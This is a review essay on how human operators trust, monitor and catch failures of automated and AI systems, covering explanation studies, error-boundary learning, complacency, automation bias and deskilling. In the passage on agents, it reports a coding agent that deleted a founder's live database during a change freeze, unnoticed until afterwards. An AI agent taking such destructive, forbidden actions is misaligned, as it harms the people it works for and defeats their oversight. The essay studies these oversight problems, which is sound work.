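One objection to explanations is that they make people trust a system more without making them better at judging it. A study by Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), *The Journey or the Destination*, lends this some support. They sent 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that departed from the planned route. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation but held steady when it gave one. The success of the new route compared with the plan affected trust by a similar amount with or without an explanation, so explaining raised trust without making it more responsive to how well the robot had done.

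In Chen and colleagues' study of tutors, written reasoning from the AI made people accept more of its correct judgements and more of its incorrect ones. Accuracy did not change significantly. People spent about 11 seconds on each item with the reasoning and about six when they saw only the AI's verdict.

Defenders of explanations can reply that more trust is an improvement when people have been rejecting good advice, as in the vehicle task, where students accepted more correct advice without accepting more incorrect advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) makes a similar case using a simulated task of avoiding collisions between ships. In an earlier experiment, people had followed an aid's advice 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time. When the researchers told participants in advance which factors the aid considered, people followed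 it more and steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the navigation rules participants had learned, so people may have followed it more because its advice now made more sense to them. A second experiment found no benefit from showing the aid's confidence.

The reply is convincing for average accuracy but less so for safety. If a system is right 99% of the time, getting people to accept more of its correct advice can raise average accuracy even if they still accept all of its incorrect advice. An operator whose main job is to catch failures needs to reject more of the incorrect advice, and showing the aid's calculations did not lead people to do so in the vehicle task.

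### Does it take expertise to read a display?

A display can show a novice what a system has done, but not always whether it was right to do it. In the vehicle task, anyone could learn in 20 minutes that a missing rain symbol meant an error. In most professional work, errors are harder to learn to spot. For example, the baggage aid's frame showed students where to look, but they still had to recognise what was inside it.

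Even the simple vehicle display seems to have taken practice to use. In their second experiment, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues varied the order in which 88 students saw the different displays. In the first block of 50 missions, showing the calculations made no difference to how well students told right advice from wrong, but in the third block, students who saw the calculations did better than those who didn't. These comparisons are between separate groups of about 30 students each, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a detailed display helps people more once they know the task.

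The most direct test would give experts and novices the same displays, but such experiments are rare. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite several studies of experts, in fields including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, that generally found better performance with more transparent systems. But results from a nuclear control room cannot be compared directly with results from students choosing between imaginary vehicles. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* cites a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations raised trust among domain experts but not among non-experts. The experts may have understood the explanations better, but higher trust does not show that they judged the system more accurately.

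Chen and colleagues' study did give tutors and non-tutors the same explanations.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, verdict and reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Wrong when the AI was right, verdict only | 21% | 13% |
| Wrong when the AI was right, verdict and reasoning | 16% | 12% |

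The reasoning seems to have changed the tutors' answers more, in both directions, and brought them closer to the non-tutors' answers. Chen and colleagues did not report testing whether this difference between the groups was statistically significant. More importantly, the tutors were no better than the non-tutors at the task without AI, perhaps because everyone had just completed a short course on effective praise. Because the experiment compared people with different jobs rather than different levels of skill at the task, it cannot show whether real skill helps someone recognise a bad explanation.

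Another approach is to help novices form their own judgement instead of showing them the system's reasoning. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) examined people using a question-answering system. People who lacked the background information needed to check its answers still agreed with 61% of the incorrect ones. When people had that information, their reliance better matched whether the system was correct, but they were more confident in their remaining mistakes than people without it.

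## How do operators learn where a system's limits lie?

Operators who can neither check a system's answers nor follow its calculations may still learn the conditions in which it fails. A driver may not know why a car brakes needlessly under bridges, but can learn to expect it at the next one. This is boundary recognition, which means noticing from cues that a system is approaching a limit before it fails. Laboratory evidence shows that people can learn simple, consistent limits when they get feedback. The evidence that experienced operators do the same in the field comes mostly from their own accounts. Some limits also have no learnable cues.

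### One estimate for each condition

To predict when a system will fail, an operator needs a separate estimate of its reliability in each condition, as Operator B has for the survey drone. The simplest way to get these estimates is to apply the same learning rule to each condition separately, so that a failure in rain lowers only the estimate for rain.

When operators judge reliability separately for each combination of conditions, each estimate rests on fewer cases. An operator who has seen 300 uses without a failure can be fairly sure that the overall failure rate is below 1%. But suppose three features might matter: rain or dry, day or night, city or motorway. These make eight combinations, with about 37 uses each if the 300 are evenly spread. A failure rate of 8% in any one combination would still be plausible. With five such features, there are 32 combinations with about nine uses each,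 and a failure rate of about 27% in any one would be plausible. In practice, operators have to group conditions together. They might guess, perhaps wrongly, that rain matters and darkness doesn't.

Operators also have to notice when a limit is approaching. An operator may know that the drone often fails in heavy rain and still not notice the weather getting worse. The warning cue may be in the environment, like rain or faded lane markings, or in the system's own behaviour, like a run of small steering corrections. It has to come early enough for the operator to respond. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Mach-E in San Antonio, a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a cue that becomes visible 100 metres before the trouble leaves about three seconds to notice it, decide and act.

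### Recognition on the fireground

The best-known account of how experienced people spot trouble comes from firefighting. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters who had commanded at fires and rescues and averaged 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult incident, and the researchers identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. At more than 80% of these points, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and did what usually worked. Commanders reported weighing one option against another at only 16 of the 156 points.

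One of these commanders arrived at a plastics factory and saw smoke coming out of the front. He took it for a simple fire and had his crew aim their hoses at the source of the smoke. If they were hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded the fire was burning further inside and sent firefighters onto the roof to let out the heat. They reported that one section felt spongy. He went up, felt it himself and ordered everyone off, because the fire was probably right below them.

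An operator supervising an automated system could go through the same stages. Suppose a driver sees faded lane markings ahead. The car drifted on similar stretches of road before, so the driver expects it to drift again and can watch more closely, slow down or take the wheel. If the car holds its lane, the driver should reconsider what the markings mean. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes this last step as part of Klein's model, in which people reassess and look for more information when a situation does not match their expectations. This step depends largely on having an expectation in the first place, since smoke that stays the same colour for a minute would mean little to someone who did not expect it to change.

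Applying the model to automation is an inference, because the commanders were reading fires, not machines. The study also included no novices and relied on participants' memories of incidents chosen for being hard. Klein and colleagues accept that introspection gives no direct access to how people think. Fast recognition also doesn't always find the best action. One commander, rescuing a woman hanging from the supports of a motorway sign, went through four options in under a minute and chose a ladder belt. She slipped through it and fell, but a crew below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler.

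Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, to establish when expert intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that the environment must contain valid cues and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found cues that were not yet in the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. According to Kahneman and Klein, experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust, because people can be just as confident when neither condition holds.

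### Learning an error boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how people learn a system's limits when the experimenter controls the cues. Online workers judged whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept an AI's recommendation or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing.

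The researchers made the true defects random, so nobody could judge an object by looking at it. The only way to earn money was to learn the "error boundary", the rule that determined which objects Marvin got wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The design therefore separates experience with the system from skill in the task.

If Marvin is right about an object with probability *p*, accepting its advice earns on average

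4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. Suppose small circles make up a quarter of the objects. Marvin is then right 75% of the time, and a worker who knew only that figure would never accept its advice and would earn nothing. A worker who knew about the small circles would accept the advice on everything else and earn $3 per 100 objects.

On average, workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as they gained experience. The researchers traced one worker who, after an early loss, learned to override Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker realised that colour was irrelevant only after several more losses, including another on a small red circle. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

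That worker learned from losses that the first rule was too narrow. A rule that is too broad is harder to correct. Someone who had decided that Marvin failed on all small shapes would have computed the answer for every small square. Because computing paid nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, they would never have learned from the payoff that its advice on squares was good.

Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when a single pair of features, such as red and square, described Marvin's errors than when either of two pairs did. They generally earned less when objects had more visible features, as expected given the larger number of possible combinations. But for a given number of visible features, they earned more when it took more features to describe the errors. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to such errors being more specific. A boundary can therefore be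 simple even if it takes more than one feature to describe.

They also varied how consistently Marvin followed its rule. The payoffs in the table are calculated from the rates of error.

| Wrong on objects that fit the rule | Wrong on other objects | Average payoff for accepting advice on other objects | What workers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved with practice |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved with practice |
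| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but were slow to trust correct advice |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Barely improved: about half made the best choice |

In all four conditions, the best strategy was to compute for objects that fit the rule and accept advice on the rest. In the last condition, however, a worker who refused all advice gave up only one cent per object and avoided every 16-cent loss. Some workers who did this may have learned the rule but preferred to avoid the risk.

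The results probably overstate people's ability to learn. Each condition began with 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed. The remaining workers had immediate feedback, a clear penalty for misplaced trust and no other task to do.

### When an update moves the boundary

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make the person and the AI perform worse together if it introduces errors where the person has learned to trust the AI. Bansal and colleagues showed this in another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.

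A hypothetical example with Marvin's payoffs shows how. Of 100 objects, 20 are small circles. Version 1 gets all of these wrong and the other 80 right. A worker who has learned this accepts advice on the 80 and earns 320 cents. Version 2 gets every small circle right but is wrong about 10 large squares that version 1 judged correctly. It is 90% accurate instead of 80%. The worker, still following the old rule, now accepts 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and earns

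70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents.

Someone who had learned version 2's boundary would earn 360. If all ten of version 2's errors had been on small circles, someone following the old rule would still have earned 320.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with "backward compatibility", the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They recommend that, during training, developers penalise new errors on cases the old version got right, and sometimes give up a little accuracy for a boundary that people can learn.

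### What drivers report

Tesla drivers describe learning the system's limits much as these experiments suggest. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) for at least six months. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and highways, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. Fifteen of the 17 used it at least 90% of the time.

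Some drivers said they had become better at spotting early signs that the system would have difficulty, such as particular lane markings or junction layouts. Others limited where they used it. One switched it on only in traffic and on road trips, and another used it only on stretches of road where they knew it worked well.

The Tesla drivers had learned most of what they knew about the system's limits informally. Several said they had received no structured instruction from Tesla, so they relied on trial and error, YouTube videos and other owners. Some had heard about sudden braking for no reason, hesitant merging and awkward junctions before experiencing these problems themselves. Professional safety drivers seem to work in a similar way. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chu and colleagues in which 26 safety drivers took over early, steered or braked in anticipation, and depended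 heavily on tips from their peers.

Because failures are rare, it makes sense for drivers to learn about them from each other. But people are more likely to post a video of a dramatic failure than of an uneventful drive, so online videos can show that a problem exists but are a poor guide to how often it happens.

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, asked 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the earlier test version of FSD why they switched the automation off. Many of the reasons involved the system's limits. Drivers took over when they expected the system to fail or thought it unsuited to the weather or the road, and on roads where they had not used it before. After a software release, some used it briefly to test its limits and others stopped using it for a while.

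The drivers also took over because they enjoyed driving, were short of time, had uncomfortable passengers or were embarrassed by how the car behaved in front of others. So the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how many limits a driver has recognised. Data from test vehicles have the same weakness. Test drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), because they felt uncomfortable or as a precaution. Some of those takeovers may have prevented a crash, and others may have been unnecessary.

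An operator who takes over cannot see whether the system would have failed. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel at faded lane markings never finds out whether the car would have drifted. To show that the driver recognises a limit, researchers would need to know how often the car fails with and without faded markings, and how often the driver takes over in each case. Interviews do not provide these figures, and drivers cannot report signs they missed. A manufacturer might obtain some of the missing data by replaying the car's sensor recordings in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

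Drivers' accounts can also include claims they could not check. One of the 17 recalled a storm so heavy that the driver could barely see through the windscreen, yet was sure that the car "saw everything and drove perfectly". Both groups of interviewees also came largely from online communities of Tesla owners, which probably include few people who had given up on the system.

### Limits that nobody can learn to recognise

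Some systems fail abruptly when they reach their limits. Larwood and colleagues give the example of systems that work like a lookup table and cannot respond to any input they did not encounter in training. The performance of such a system does not decline gradually as it nears its limits, so operators cannot rely on a decline to warn them.

They distinguish this from instability, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. In their invented example, an air traffic control aid keeps changing its recommended landing order. An operator could treat these changes as a warning sign because they are visible on the screen. The operator gets no such warning of the same weakness when the input crosses a threshold only once.

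In other cases, the system's limits depend on something the operator cannot perceive. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases which differ for the model may look identical to the person, who then sees its errors as random. One of the FSD drivers described junctions that the car had handled the same way 98 times out of 100 before doing something different "out of the blue". More practice would help this driver estimate the failure rate, but not predict which crossing would go wrong. Unless the driver finds a cue that does, they must either supervise all 100 crossings closely or drive all 100 by hand.

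Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Drivers can also distort their own evidence, though less seriously. Two drivers interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at junctions or stop signs. This keeps traffic moving but prevents them from learning whether the car would have set off safely without help.

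Software updates shorten the time available to learn. One driver told Mukherjee and colleagues that they had to rebuild trust after each update as they worked out what the car could now do. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because drivers interviewed months apart might be describing different software. A worker in Bansal and colleagues' study needed about 45 rounds to learn a rule about small circles. A driver who met one kind of awkward junction twice a week would need more than five months to see it 45 times, and an update during that time could change how the car handled it.

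### Predicting where language models fail

Language models combine several of these difficulties. People use them for a very wide range of tasks, often cannot see what separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, and may find that a new version has replaced the one they were used to.

Operators can misjudge a model's limits if they reason about it as if it were a person. They may assume, for example, that a model that solves a hard problem in a subject can also solve an easy one, as a person usually can. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared how more than 80 models ranked on 37 standard tests and found that some abilities that people expect to go together were unrelated in the models. A user who saw a model succeed at one task could therefore be wrong to expect success at a related one. The study included very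 few models with more than 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the finding may not apply to the strongest ones. It also compared models with each other and did not test people's predictions of what models would do.

Another shortcut is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. In the terms used for human operators, the models had poor calibration but some resolution. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two kinds of task apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. A user could correct a constant bias by lowering every estimate, but on multi-step tasks several leading models became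 more overconfident as they went along, so the right correction would keep changing.

Knowing more about how a language model works does not necessarily help people catch its errors. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences, some with spelling or grammatical mistakes. One group watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it worked. The second group understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much.

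The explanation may also have failed to help because the researchers inserted the mistakes at a fixed rate. The mistakes did not arise from the way the assistant worked, so nobody could have used the explanation to predict them. This result may also be fragile. In a pilot study with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had heard how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others.

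In a direct test, people would predict which tasks in a set a model will get wrong, and researchers would compare those predictions with the model's answers. None of these three studies did that. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) observes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with it. The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* improved with practice, but showing that they had learned the AI's limits would also require evidence that they could identify the kinds of question it got wrong.

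With agents that act on their own, a user may have to make that prediction before handing over the task, because an early sign of failure is useful only if the user sees it before the agent acts. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 reported incidents and found that what people could notice, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between their check-ins. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. Such reports leave out the tasks that went well and often include little about what the user could see at the time, so we can't tell from them how often a failure comes with a warning.

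## Why do experienced operators still miss failures?

Operators who know where a system tends to fail can still miss a failure, because they may not be looking for it when it happens. In experiments, pilots, air traffic controllers, radiologists and surgeons have missed errors, often ones they had the skill to catch. The main reason seems to be that people pay less attention to work a reliable system is already doing.

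Researchers use two overlapping terms for this problem. Complacency is checking a system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is acting on the system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as cutting where a faulty display indicates, and errors of omission, such as passing a scan as healthy because the software marked nothing on it.

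### Competing tasks

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) is the classic demonstration of complacency. Participants in a simple flight simulation had to keep a target centred and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

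People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. They caught about 97% of faults when they had only the gauges to watch, so the faults were easy to see for anyone who looked. The constant and variable automation both missed about 28% of faults on average, so the number of failures doesn't explain the difference. People seem to have checked the automation less when its reliability was constant, even if it was consistently poor.

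Those participants were not professional pilots, but later experiments found a similar problem in professionals. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that experienced pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engines than when they did so themselves. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when aircraft would come too close together. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when they worked without the aid. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

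These results show that expertise is not enough to protect operators from complacency. Finding conflicts on radar is a central part of a controller's job, and the controllers did it worse when they had an aid that had stopped working. The results do not show that experts are as complacent as novices, because that comparison would require both groups to do the same task.

Practice on the simulation does not seem to solve the problem either. An hour of it did not remove the effect, and in their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that simple practice cannot overcome complacency in either novices or experts.

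Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias through attention. Operators with several tasks must divide their attention, and the manual tasks need it constantly because a target drifts as soon as nobody is steering. The automated task usually goes well without any attention. Each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer, and the operator gains time for the manual tasks. An operator may also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, so counting glances can underestimate the problem.

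On this account, domain expertise helps less than one might expect because it helps people understand what they see, and a controller who doesn't look at the radar has nothing to interpret. Years of using a reliable system could even make matters worse, since the operator has skipped many checks without consequence. This is an inference, because the pilots and controllers in these experiments were experienced in their jobs, not in using the particular aid.

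### The first failure

If trust builds up over a run of successes, operators should be least prepared for a system's first failure. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. The delta rule predicts something like it, because a long run of successes makes failure seem almost impossible. At a learning rate of 0.1, one failure then lowers the operator's estimate of the system's reliability to about 90%, so the operator should watch more closely for the next failure.

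Some experiments have found that people handle the first failure worse than later ones, but others have not. The effect is hard to test because each participant can experience only one first failure. If ten of 20 people miss it, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so a moderate difference from the second failure would be hard to detect.

Under the same delta rule, 22 successes after that failure bring the estimate back to 99%. If a system fails once a month, its tenth failure may therefore surprise the operator almost as much as its first. An experiment with failures a few minutes apart could find a strong first-failure effect, but that would be little evidence of how operators respond to failures a month apart.

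### Wrong advice about a single case

Professionals also miss errors when they have one case in front of them and nothing else to do. Morais and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with mock-ups of AI overlays suggesting where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (61%) and 77% of the correct ones, according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter.

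The surgeons could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to improve their overall accuracy. The published percentages imply that about 160 suggestions were correct, so accepting every suggestion would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for the surgeons. That comparison treats all errors as equal. A surgeon might reasonably reject several good suggestions to avoid one dangerous cut, but these surgeons still accepted most of the dangerous suggestions.

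Some of the 43 acceptances may not have been due to automation bias, because the surgeon might have cut in the wrong place even without the overlay. Still images also lack much of what surgeons use in an operation, where they can move the camera and pull tissue aside to see behind it.

A stricter measure counts only cases in which someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for the system's wrong one. By this measure, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts. Those with more experience depended less on the AI. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists gave up a correct answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Participants in both studies had to form their own view first, because the measure requires it, and this may itself protect against automation bias.

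An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) looked, using a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

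| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so the very experienced radiologists were better at recognising wrong suggestions, rather than just rejecting more advice. The dermatologists and the endoscopists examining Barrett's oesophagus did not show this advantage. Yet even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

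These figures do not isolate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the other column. A comparison with radiologists working alone avoids that problem. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer. On such cases, unassisted radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 32% higher than that of radiologists using the AI. The assisted radiologists were making errors of omission, missing cancers that the AI had not pointed out.

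The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. The rates of 7% among pathologists and 61% among surgeons therefore do not mean that surgeons are more easily misled, particularly as the two studies counted different things.

### Evidence that the system is wrong

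Physicians in a recent study made little use of feedback that could have helped them catch a faulty system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited people online who said they worked as doctors and asked them to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

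The drug worked in the first experiment (105 participants) but not in the second (118). At the end, participants rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the number of percentage points by which the drug raised the chance of recovery.

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
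| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and still believed them after 60 results. In the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, although it was worthless. Their ratings did not predict how closely they followed it.

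This is partly excusable. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones, so recovery rates in the two groups would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. One physician's results could not rule out a modest real difference, so someone who had assumed the labels were sound had some reason to keep believing them. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, because the disease was fictional, the participants had no relevant medical knowledge, and doctors learn to work within established classifications.

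The result for the useless drug is harder to excuse. The average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. Chance typically produces a difference of about 17 points between groups of that size, so the physicians should have seen that a benefit of 47 points was very unlikely. Their ratings were almost the same in the two experiments, although the drug made a large difference in one and none in the other. In both, 70% of treated patients recovered, which suggests the physicians judged the drug mainly by the patients they treated and gave little weight to those who recovered without it.

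The physicians in the first experiment followed the label and left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they lost most of their chance to test it. Operators can make a similar mistake. If they let an automatic controller run whenever it seems to be doing well, they never find out whether manual control would have done better.

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public. In the new experiments, a medical qualification did not give people a general habit of checking an AI's classifications against outcomes. The experiments did not include non-physicians, so they cannot show that medical training makes no difference. They also did not test doctors in their own specialty, where knowledge of the disease might have made the labels look wrong.

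### Whether skills fade

Experts who rely on a system may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of experienced Polish endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

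The study did not assign patients at random, and critics soon proposed other explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the main objections: the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, the study had only 19 endoscopists, and it did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. A decline in skill would also be expected to reduce the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

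A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) 5 mm or larger.

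| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced endoscopists may still have lost a modest amount of skill, since the results are consistent with a fall to about 23%. A lasting decline as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, is just outside the plausible range, though the two studies measured different kinds of growth.

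Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish effect may therefore be real but temporary, in which case it may have more to do with attention than with skill. An endoscopist used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively on a day without the boxes, then return to old habits after they stop using AI altogether.

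The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may also have mostly ignored it and kept practising their own skills. Only six took part, and three did better at the end than at the start while three did worse.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that endoscopists' unaided detection rates held steady after their hospital introduced AI, and that those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because endoscopists may have improved anyway over the study's three years, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

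The evidence that AI erodes endoscopists' skills is weak. If operators in some other job did lose skills this way, they would do worse when working alone. They would also be worse at judging the system, because without feedback people can only compare its answers with their own.

### When it is rational not to look

In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), the psychologist Neville Moray argued that many experiments on complacency do not show that operators did anything wrong. Checking a system takes time from other work, so an ideal operator would rarely check a very reliable one, and would miss some failures without being complacent. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would check the system (Moray called checking at this rate "eutactic") and then show that real operators check it less.

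A simple calculation shows how far this argument can go. Suppose an operator has ten seconds to catch a failure before it does damage. Let *q* be the chance that a failure begins in any ten-second period, *K* the cost of missing it and *c* the cost of one look, in time taken from other tasks. Looking every ten seconds is worthwhile only if

*qK* > *c*.

If the system fails once an hour, the probability *q* of a failure in the ten seconds between looks is 1/360. If missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad as the effort of one look, the expected benefit of each look is 1,000/360, or about 2.8 times the effort, and the operator should keep looking. If the system fails once every ten hours, the expected benefit is only 0.28 times the effort, so an operator who knew the failure rate exactly and acted on it perfectly would never look and would miss every failure.

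Moray's point applies to several of the experiments in this section. An experimenter who scores only missed failures ignores what participants gained on their other tasks by checking less. The argument explains the 1993 results less well, because the same two failure rates occurred in both conditions, and a well-informed operator would have checked as closely at a given rate whether or not it was about to change. A defender of Moray could answer that the participants were not well informed, and that people have good reason to keep checking a system that has changed once.

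The defence doesn't hold when a missed failure would do great harm and looking takes little effort. If missing a failure is 100,000 times as bad as the interruption of a look, checking every ten seconds is worthwhile even when the system fails once in ten hours, because each look then prevents, on average, about 28 times as much harm as it causes. The driver in San Antonio had little to do but watch the road, and the failure killed someone, so looking at the console for nearly all of the last five seconds was not a sensible use of attention, however reliable the car had been until then.

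An operator can therefore be good at estimating a system's reliability but bad at monitoring it, or the reverse. Someone who wrongly believes that a drone fails half the time will probably watch it closely and catch nearly every failure. A good estimate helps an operator decide how often to look, but the operator still has to look that often, for hours, while other work competes for attention. Asking experts how often a system fails doesn't show whether they will keep checking it. To find that out, an examiner would have to make the system fail while they were busy with something else.

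## Does telling operators about a system's limits help?

Telling operators about a system's limits improves their knowledge and usually lowers their trust where the system is weak, but it changes their behaviour less reliably. It can help most at the start, when a warning lets operators learn about a limit before they run into it unexpectedly, but they tend to forget limits they never encounter.

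### Knowing when as well as how often

In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed a model of situation-specific trust, in which operators should learn when an aid is reliable, not just how often. With the survey drone, for example, more missions succeeded when the operator knew to take over in the rain. Knowing about the rain helps because it changes the operator's decision. If people flying by hand completed only half of their missions, letting the drone fly itself would be the better choice even in rain, and knowing about the weather wouldn't help.

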